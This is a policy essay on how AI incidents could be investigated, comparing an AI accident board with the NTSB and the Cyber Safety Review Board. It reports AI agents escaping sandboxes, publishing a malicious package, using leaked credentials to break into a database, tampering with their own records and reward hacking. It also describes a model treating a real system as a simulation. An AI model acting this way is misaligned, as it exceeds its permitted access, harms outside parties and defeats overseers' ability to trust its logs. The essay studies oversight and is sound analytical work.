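A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If the agent disguises a command before the log records it, the chain will preserve the disguised version. It also can't show that the log is complete, because an agent running on an unmonitored computer leaves no entries. Anyone who controls the log can delete or rewrite entries made since the last fingerprint was sent off-site without detection. The chain can reveal that an entry was changed but can't restore the original, so the developer still needs a backup.

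### METR's list

METR set out what outside investigators would need in July 2026, soon after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder, it wanted them to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview staff
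- search the training data with AI classifiers, which label each record according to written instructions, to see how often similar behaviour had occurred in training

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggested ablation tests, in which the developer retrains a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour goes away. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested first publishing basic facts from a narrower one.

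OpenAI gave METR only part of this access, and METR's agreement with Anthropic looks better. It lasts eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as METR needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

### Can investigators find the root cause?

Anthropic's examination of its own models is the best available test of METR's list, because the company already had everything on it. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. An outside firm had built a hacking exercise and told the model it had no internet access, but had left the connection open by mistake. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a security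 company's database.

In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 repeatedly described all this as a simulation. To test whether that was a reasonable mistake, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified the system as real in only about 1 percent of its steps. It could evidently recognise the evidence but interpreted it differently once it was committed to its plan.

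Anthropic then returned to particular moments in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. In one test, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the model carried on with the plan about as often as before. When Anthropic added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

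A reminder to stay within the task also had a brief effect. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more steps since. This suggests that part of the cause was the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing. An investigator who could only read the transcript could not have discovered this.

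These experiments resemble putting a pilot in a simulator after a crash, with the advantage that an investigator can repeat the same moment hundreds of times. When Anthropic rebuilt the whole exercise, its newer models did severe harm in about 30 percent of runs, but only when their output expressed a belief that the environment was fake. Because the environment really was fake, it is hard to know what the models would do in a real one, just as it is with a pilot in a simulator.

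Anthropic was less able to explain where the behaviour came from. It searched its training records and found examples of biased reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that training had not directly rewarded such reasoning. It could not identify a single root cause, but it suspects that reward hacking contributed to some of the related behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the task instead of doing it properly.

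Some experimental evidence supports that suspicion. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack scenario and tested eight models in it, none of which carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38 percent of runs. Such training can therefore produce a model that carries out the attack, but an investigator would need access to OpenAI's training records to establish whether this is what happened with OpenAI's model.

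An ablation test, which retrains the model without one part of its training, could come closer to an answer, but retraining a leading model from scratch is extremely expensive. Researchers could start from a late checkpoint or use a smaller model instead, but the result might behave differently from the original. If several parts of the training each contributed a little, removing one might change almost nothing, and investigators could wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

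METR's list is therefore enough to establish what happened and often what triggered it, but it may not explain why the model was disposed to act that way. An accident board can still learn a lot from this information. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Similarly, the NTSB could attribute the wrong turn at JFK to distraction without explaining the pilots' psychology. But thousands of copies of a model may be at work elsewhere with the same disposition, so fixing one test environment leaves more of the danger in place than retraining one crew would.

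Who investigates also matters. Anthropic chose which experiments to run and how to interpret them, though it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check. An outsider with the same access might also have found no root cause, but readers would have less reason to doubt that the search was thorough.

### Who can already demand evidence

The EU has the strongest existing powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model, either directly or through independent experts, and the Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or by other technical means. Fines for refusing or supplying misleading information are far larger than the NTSB's, at up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual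 revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack ended. The powers exist mainly to check compliance and assess serious risks across the EU. The articles that create them cover documents and models but contain no provision for questioning engineers under oath. They also do not require a developer to preserve evidence before the Commission asks for it.

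In the United States, several authorities can compel evidence, but none has the job of explaining AI incidents. State attorneys general have used consumer protection law, with the mixed results that California describes. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions for a general study without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it used this power on seven companies that offered chatbots as companions. The commission could probably use the same power to study agents that escape control, but its staff are mostly lawyers and economists.

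The FBI can get a search warrant if it has evidence of a crime, but hacking laws generally require a person to have intended the break-in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack on Hugging Face. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but their investigations depend on who controls the committee. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53, but the law doesn't give it the power to enter a laboratory or run a model. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it, would give auditors wide access, but only to the developers it covers.

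### Protecting secrets, users and weights

Developers have good reasons to worry about handing over this material, because training methods are valuable trade secrets and a leak could help a competitor or a foreign government. The NTSB's rules offer a workable answer, since they limit what the board may publish rather than what its investigators may see. AI investigators could also keep the most sensitive records in a locked room at the developer's offices, as long as they could take notes that the developer could not read.

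User privacy is harder to protect because customers' conversations can contain almost anything. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered OpenAI to keep all of ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users. The general duty to keep output ended that September, but the court later made the company hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

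An accident board should rarely need to go that far. The Hugging Face attack and all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests, where the records contain few customer secrets, so keeping records of internal runs for a long time would do little harm to privacy. For released products, a developer could keep full records only of the sessions connected to an incident. A hash chain still works after deletions if it links fingerprints of the entries instead of their full text. The developer can then erase a user's message and keep its fingerprint, which shows that a message existed. It should mix a random number into each fingerprint and erase that number with the message, or someone could recover a short message by testing guesses against the fingerprint.

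Copies of the weights are the most dangerous thing to hand over, since a thief could run the model without any safeguards. Investigators rarely need a copy. They can run the model on the developer's computers, disconnected from the internet, and have the developer's engineers do any work on its internals. They would need to verify that the developer had not substituted a safer version. If the developer had sent a regulator a fingerprint of the weights when the incident began, investigators could recalculate it from the file and compare the two. They would also have to watch the engineers load that file, because a matching fingerprint does not show which model is answering the questions.

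## Proposals for an AI accident board and the objections to them

No American agency is responsible for sending investigators into an AI developer after an incident. Several groups called for an official inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but fewer wanted a permanent body that would also investigate future incidents.

### The proposals

Arnold and Llerena argued for a permanent body in The Guardian in September 2026. Common Dreams quotes their call for a federal investigator with the power to compel documents and testimony, and with staff who can examine the models involved. They model their proposal on the NTSB and cite the rule that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

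To protect developers, the proposal would also limit the investigator's powers. The investigator could open an investigation only when an incident met "clear triggers", and would have to keep to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information. One agency would have priority, so a developer would not have to answer the same questions from several. METR and other outside experts could still take part, but as partners of the government rather than at the company's invitation.

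An investigator also has to learn that an incident has happened. At an event in August, Arnold called voluntary reports from AI companies insufficient and asked for mandatory ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). Arnold also wanted the government to see more of how developers use models internally, and to prepare its response before the next major incident.

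Two coalition letters were less ambitious. In one, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led a coalition in asking the Trump administration for an independent investigation supported by independent auditors. The investigation would cover how the breach happened, whether the existing safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another breach, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. OpenAI's agreement with METR had excluded the question about safeguards.

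About 40 organisations sent the other letter, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), on July 31. They asked Congress to investigate the attack and consider independent oversight, while leaving states free to pass stronger protections. A congressional inquiry could start quickly and use subpoenas. But when it ended, its staff would move to other subjects, and the next investigators would have to learn the field from scratch.

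Before the attack, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had proposed an investigative safety board to find the root causes of significant AI incidents, alongside a national system for reporting them. Other proposals cover only incident reporting. In December 2025 the Future Society, a nonprofit, called for a national incident database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). In June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill that would require developers to report high-risk incidents to the federal government (PYMNTS summarises it).

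*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, beginning with the policy goal. How much detail a report needs depends on that goal. Short reports are enough for counting incidents and spotting trends, but nobody could have worked out from a short report why 700 agents attacked Hugging Face.

| Proposal | Who would run it | What it would cover | Power over developers |
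| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arnold and Llerena | A permanent federal investigator | Serious incidents that meet set triggers | Can compel documents and testimony |
| Carson and Steinhauser's letter | The Trump administration, with independent auditors | The Hugging Face attack | Whatever existing agencies have |
| Public Citizen's letter | Congress | The Hugging Face attack, and gaps in the law | Congressional subpoenas |
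| Moran's bill | The federal government | High-risk incidents | Developers must report |
| Croxton and colleagues' hub | Probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Failures and hazards | None, since reporting is voluntary |

The current administration may not want any of these proposals. In September 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to the President, told developers who had talked of slowing down to stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to The News International. Sacks was not discussing an accident board, but a White House that shares his view is unlikely to propose one.

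### What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried a small accident board for computer security. In 2021, after Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to get into federal agencies, President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). It began work in 2022 and finished three reviews.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's most important review covered a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers stole tens of thousands of emails from senior US officials through Microsoft's email service. The board's report, in March 2024, found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and criticised its security culture. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then told all staff that if security ever conflicted with another priority, they should "Do Security". Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety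 Review Board?*, considers this a major success for a board less than three years old. Greene is not a neutral judge, since he led the team that drafted Biden's order and later served on the board. Still, the board did get a public response from Microsoft, even though it was only advisory and had no power to punish anyone.

Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, but it sells a great deal of software to the US government and had good reason to keep officials happy. The CSRB could not issue subpoenas, so a company with less to lose could have refused. Greene wants a successor board to have a limited power to compel cooperation, perhaps with approval from officials outside the board, and expects that it would rarely need to use that power.

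The board was also tiny, with about five full-time staff and a budget of $2.8 million when the NTSB had 400 staff and $153 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*. Its members all kept their day jobs as senior officials or as executives at companies such as Google and Verizon. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency that supported the board's work, calls this mixture "unique and valuable" in *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)*.

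In *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, a statement to a Senate committee, Wheeler (2024) was less impressed with the board. Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked this way, its investigators would include the head of the FAA and the chief pilot at Boeing. Executives know the technology, but they may go easy on their employer or be tempted to go hard on a competitor. Some board members had to recuse themselves from the Microsoft review.

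The CSRB never investigated SolarWinds, the hack that led Biden to create it. In *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, testimony to the same committee, Herr (2024) suggests this may have been because an investigation could have embarrassed the government, or because the board doubted that it could get the evidence without subpoenas. Robert Silvers, the board's chairman, said instead that the board had decided "together with the White House" to start with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software (quoted by CyberScoop). That may have been a sensible first case, but an accident board should not choose its cases with the White House when the government may be at fault.

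Wheeler thought the Cyber Safety Review Board's first two reviews were too easy. The second looked at Lapsus$, a hacking group that had often got past weak login checks. Wheeler compared the reviews to a finding that the 1935 TWA crash that killed Senator Cutting happened because the pilot flew into the ground. An AI board could make the same mistake if it concluded that a developer should stop its agents from escaping but didn't explain how they had escaped.

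Where the government puts the board matters too. In late 2024 the CSRB was investigating how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had broken into American telephone companies. CISA was helping the victims, who worried that whatever they told the agency would reach the board. Greene, who worked at CISA at the time, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He says tying the board so closely to CISA was perhaps the designers' biggest mistake.

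The equivalent mistake for AI would be to put the board in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests unreleased models with developers' cooperation. Developers might show its testers less if they thought investigators in the same agency could later use the information against them. The center might also have tested and approved the model under investigation. The same reasoning applies to the Under Secretary of Commerce whom the FRONTIER Act would put in charge of licensing verifiers.

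In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the whole board before it had finished the Salt Typhoon review. A short memo announced the end of several advisory committees, citing "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. The Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board was dismissed at the same time, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. Four Democratic senators complained in a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2025) that the public was losing a full account of the intrusions. A Homeland Security official said in February that the CSRB would return "at the right time", according to MeriTalk, but by September the administration had appointed no new members.

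The CSRB existed only by executive order and its members did most of the work, so dismissing them was easy and left few people to continue that work. An AI accident board therefore needs an act of Congress and a permanent staff. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling in *Slaughter*, a statute probably can't stop a President from dismissing the members, but it can keep the investigators employed and require them to investigate. The NTSB has lost several members since 2025 and still finished its report on the Washington collision.

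### Choosing the incidents

Greene regrets giving the CSRB so little guidance on what to review. He would limit a new version to specific incidents that had serious consequences and that others aren't already investigating well. Herr would have the board publish its criteria and explain each choice, and would let Congress ask why it had passed over a particular incident. These requirements would have made it harder for the board to skip SolarWinds quietly.

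Death or injury would be a poor threshold for reporting AI incidents. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A better rule would list events that a developer can recognise without judging their importance, as the NTSB's does. The list could include an agent reaching an outside computer without permission, an agent altering its own logs, and the theft of a model's weights.

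Such a list would produce many reports. California alleges that OpenAI alone lost control of its agents more than 80 times. The board would therefore need to review most incidents briefly and investigate a few in depth, including some that did no harm. The NTSB already works this way. Its members adopt only the most important reports and leave the rest to staff.

Greene also thinks a board should not begin a review until the incident is over, because the people containing an attack need to concentrate on that. Waiting is sensible for interviews and hearings, but evidence could be lost in the meantime. OpenAI replaced the first package store before anyone outside knew there was a problem. The duty to preserve records should start immediately, even if the investigators arrive later.

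Many AI incidents will also involve a crime. The NTSB hands over the lead when the evidence points to a deliberate criminal act, but the CSRB could not do that, because almost every case it looked at involved criminals or spies. Herr proposed studying the flaws in the system instead of the attackers. Likewise, if someone tricked a company's agent into stealing data, an AI board could investigate why the trick had worked while the FBI looked for the person responsible.

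### Staff, pay and conflicts of interest

The NTSB's budget gives some idea of the scale. Its 2027 request includes $39.9 million for aviation safety, with 132 full-time staff, and $17 million for research and engineering, with 48. The whole agency would have 445 staff and cost $145 million, or about $326,000 per employee, including offices and equipment. The agency handles more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year, although most involve small aircraft.

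An AI accident board would have fewer cases than the NTSB but more expensive experts. Pay at the NTSB averages about $176,000 before benefits, and leading AI developers pay many of their researchers several times that. A board with 100 staff at the NTSB's average cost per employee would need about $33 million a year. Doubling the pay and benefits of half of them would add $12 million, and 20 investigations that each used as much computing as METR's, about $400,000, would add $8 million. The rough total of $53 million is a little over a third of the NTSB's operating budget. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than finding 50 people who understand these models and have no stake in a developer.

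METR's investigators warned that relying on OpenAI's computing credits could weaken their findings (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). A public board should buy its own computing power and check important results with models from more than one company.

Herr proposed filling half the CSRB's seats with full-time members and half with part-timers from government and industry, under a full-time chair who could break ties. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) makes a similar recommendation. Greene would let the board add temporary voting members with the right expertise for each case. These arrangements would bring in people who would never take a permanent government job. But with so few leading AI developers, almost any expert from one of them would be judging an employer or a rival.

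It would be safer to give votes only to full-time members who have sold their shares in AI companies, and to hire other experts as advisers. Former employees of a developer could help examine its competitors, as long as the board disclosed their connections, but they should not work on their old employer's cases for several years after leaving.

The NTSB's party system would need changing to work for AI. The companies that take part in a crash investigation mostly buy from or sell to each other, so they can share technical details without helping a competitor. Anthropic's engineers might be the best people to check OpenAI's explanation of a training fault, but OpenAI would not want them to see how it trains its models. The victims of an incident are a better source of outside help. Hugging Face, for example, had its own logs of the attack, which also affected a customer's account at the cloud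 company Modal Labs, according to Public Citizen's letter.

### When the government runs the model

Government agencies have AI incidents too. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, was among the organisations that disclosed serious containment failures in summer 2026. An accident board that could investigate only companies would have to leave such a case to the agency responsible.

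The NTSB has authority over all civil aviation accidents but only some involving government aircraft, and the armed forces normally investigate their own crashes. At sea, however, the NTSB can investigate any accident between a government vessel and a private one. An AI board could follow a similar rule and investigate whenever a model run by the government damaged a private system or hurt a civilian. The Washington collision shows that this can work, since the NTSB blamed the FAA and made recommendations to the Army.

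Classified evidence is harder to deal with. Herr and Wheeler both argued that the CSRB should not receive classified information. Other agencies would have to declassify whatever the board needed, and the board could then publish everything it relied on. Wheeler would let it report, for example, that the intelligence agencies believed something with "medium confidence". This would keep the board's reasoning open to the public, but it would let an agency hide its own mistakes by refusing to declassify them.

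A few board members and investigators should therefore have security clearances, so they can at least check whether a refusal is justified. If the board still could not publish an important fact, it should say that something was missing and name the agency that had withheld it. For purely military incidents, Congress would probably have to rely on the armed forces' investigators and on its own intelligence and defence committees.

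### What if the first accident is a catastrophe?

Aviation became safer partly because investigators could learn from hundreds of crashes, each of which harmed relatively few people. If an early AI accident killed millions of people, investigating it well would do little to make up for the harm.

How much this matters depends on how many smaller incidents come before a catastrophe. Suppose one serious AI incident in 100 is a catastrophe, and incidents are independent of one another. On average, 99 lesser incidents would happen before the first catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe among the first ten incidents would be about 10 percent. If one in ten were a catastrophe, the average would fall to nine lesser incidents and the chance would rise to 65 percent. Nobody knows the real proportion, and it probably increases as models become more capable.

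Supporters of a board can reply that there have already been warnings. No one died in the Hugging Face attack, but the agents involved cooperated, ignored their own ethical objections and tampered with records. In aviation terms, the attack was closer to a near miss than a crash, and a board should study near misses before a worse accident happens. Without a board, the developer decides how much anyone else learns about such incidents.

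The reply is good but incomplete, because a model capable of causing a catastrophe on purpose might avoid the smaller failures that would give it away. An accident board could do little about that danger, which developers and auditors have to look for before anything goes wrong. This is a strong reason not to rely on an accident board alone, though the incidents that do happen are still worth investigating.

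### Is the AI industry too small, secretive and fast?

Airlines and aircraft makers share detailed safety standards, and one airline can usually act on a lesson from another's crash because both fly the same aircraft. In AI, a few developers each train different models by secret methods, so a finding about OpenAI's training might be useless to Google, or so revealing that OpenAI would fight to keep it from Google.

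But several developers had similar accidents within a few months. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reached outside systems, and at least some of the faults, such as an internet connection that should have been closed, did not involve secret training methods. A board could compare these cases in a way that no single company can. Herr makes the same point about computer security, where weaknesses in Microsoft's login systems played a large part in the SolarWinds attack and appeared again in later cases.

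Aviation also lacked mature standards when the Commerce Department began investigating crashes in 1926. Many of today's rules came out of those investigations and later ones. The lack of standards is a bigger problem for an auditor, who has to measure a company against them, than for an investigator, who tries to find out what happened and why.

Speed is a more serious problem. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026), the NTSB issued its final report on the Washington collision on February 17, 2026, nearly 13 months after the crash. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in that time. When METR reported on the Hugging Face attack after six weeks, OpenAI had already retired the main model involved, and Jackson and Ford expected OpenAI and Anthropic to release new ones very soon.

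An AI board could publish urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB did six weeks after the collision. It could also work faster than the NTSB usually does, since the CSRB finished its Microsoft review in about seven months. Some findings stay useful after a model is replaced. OpenAI's staff missed warnings in May and June, and a better model would not by itself have made them pass the next warning along.

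A board could also miss important causes by reporting too fast. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks had driven it. A board that had finished in the first week might have recommended stronger barriers around the test without addressing how the models were trained.

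### What if nobody can find the cause?

Investigators can examine a broken bolt, but they may never learn why a model was inclined to attack another company. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its own incidents, even though it had all its records. A board under pressure to produce a finding might choose a plausible story, and readers would give it more weight because it was official.

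Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained the digital key they used to get into the accounts, but the board still showed that Microsoft had made a series of avoidable mistakes, such as keeping an old key in service for years. An AI board could likewise recommend useful changes to a developer's tests, monitoring and staff procedures without fully explaining the model's behaviour.

Congress should let the board record a cause as undetermined, as the NTSB sometimes does, and require it to state its confidence in each finding. If the board can't explain why a model behaved dangerously, anyone deciding whether to use the model elsewhere should know that.

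### Could regulators, courts or insurers do the job?

The case for waiting to create a new agency is that existing authorities are already acting and may produce enough evidence without one. *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026) reported that fifteen Republican attorneys general had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. California also went to court.

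The Alabama subpoena shows how an investigation changes when its purpose is to enforce a law. It contains 16 requests, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. One demands the names of all staff who have voiced worries about the safety of a test, however long ago. Those names could lead to valuable witnesses, but an engineer who knows that raising a concern may put their name in a prosecutor's file has a reason to keep quiet.

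Herr points out that law enforcement sets out to prove a case, and has no particular duty to explain everything that went wrong or recommend changes. Courts can also take years, and the parties may settle before the evidence becomes public. Victims still need courts to compensate them, so a board would work alongside lawsuits rather than replace them.

A regulator with strong technical staff could investigate more effectively. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary would have many of the necessary powers. But after a major incident, people would want to know whether the Under Secretary had set weak rules or licensed a careless verifier, and the Under Secretary would have a conflict of interest in answering. Congress took crash investigations away from aviation's regulators for that reason.

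In the nineteenth century, American insurers sent engineers to inspect the steam boilers they covered, because each explosion cost them money. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover an AI developer that did not keep proper logs. But insurers do not have to publish what they learn. They also limit how much they will pay, so they have little financial reason to prevent damage far above that limit, which the worst AI accidents would cause.

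### Would developers and their staff stop talking?

OpenAI gave METR extensive access without any legal order, but a company that expects a compulsory investigation may have its lawyers control every answer, and its engineers may write less down. According to *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database*, critics of incident reporting argue that broad mandates would raise companies' costs and their risk of being sued.

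The Salt Typhoon review shows that companies worry about where their information will go. But it is odd evidence against compulsory powers, because the CSRB had none. According to Greene, the companies were more comfortable talking to agencies that conduct criminal investigations and gather intelligence than to CISA. They feared that the people helping them would pass information to the people judging them, which a clear legal barrier between the two could prevent.

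Aviation is better evidence because the NTSB has had subpoena power for decades, and the Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes that power as a backstop in an industry that is usually forthcoming. Voluntary access also has limits that compulsion would remove. Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to OpenAI that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for releasing the evidence publicly.

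The Department of Homeland Security's draft bill for the CSRB would have barred anyone from basing an enforcement action or a lawsuit against a company on information that the company had given the board voluntarily. Information that the board had to subpoena would have had no such protection, so companies would have had a reason to cooperate early.

Congress would have to word such a rule carefully for AI. If it protected the underlying records, a developer could keep its most damaging emails out of court by handing them to the board. The rule should protect only the board's copy and anything the company writes specially for the board, so that prosecutors and victims can still get the original records from the developer. Engineers need separate protection, because a company that cooperates with the board could still punish an employee for being too frank. The law could forbid developers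 to dismiss or sue staff for what they tell investigators, and could keep interview transcripts out of civil trials.
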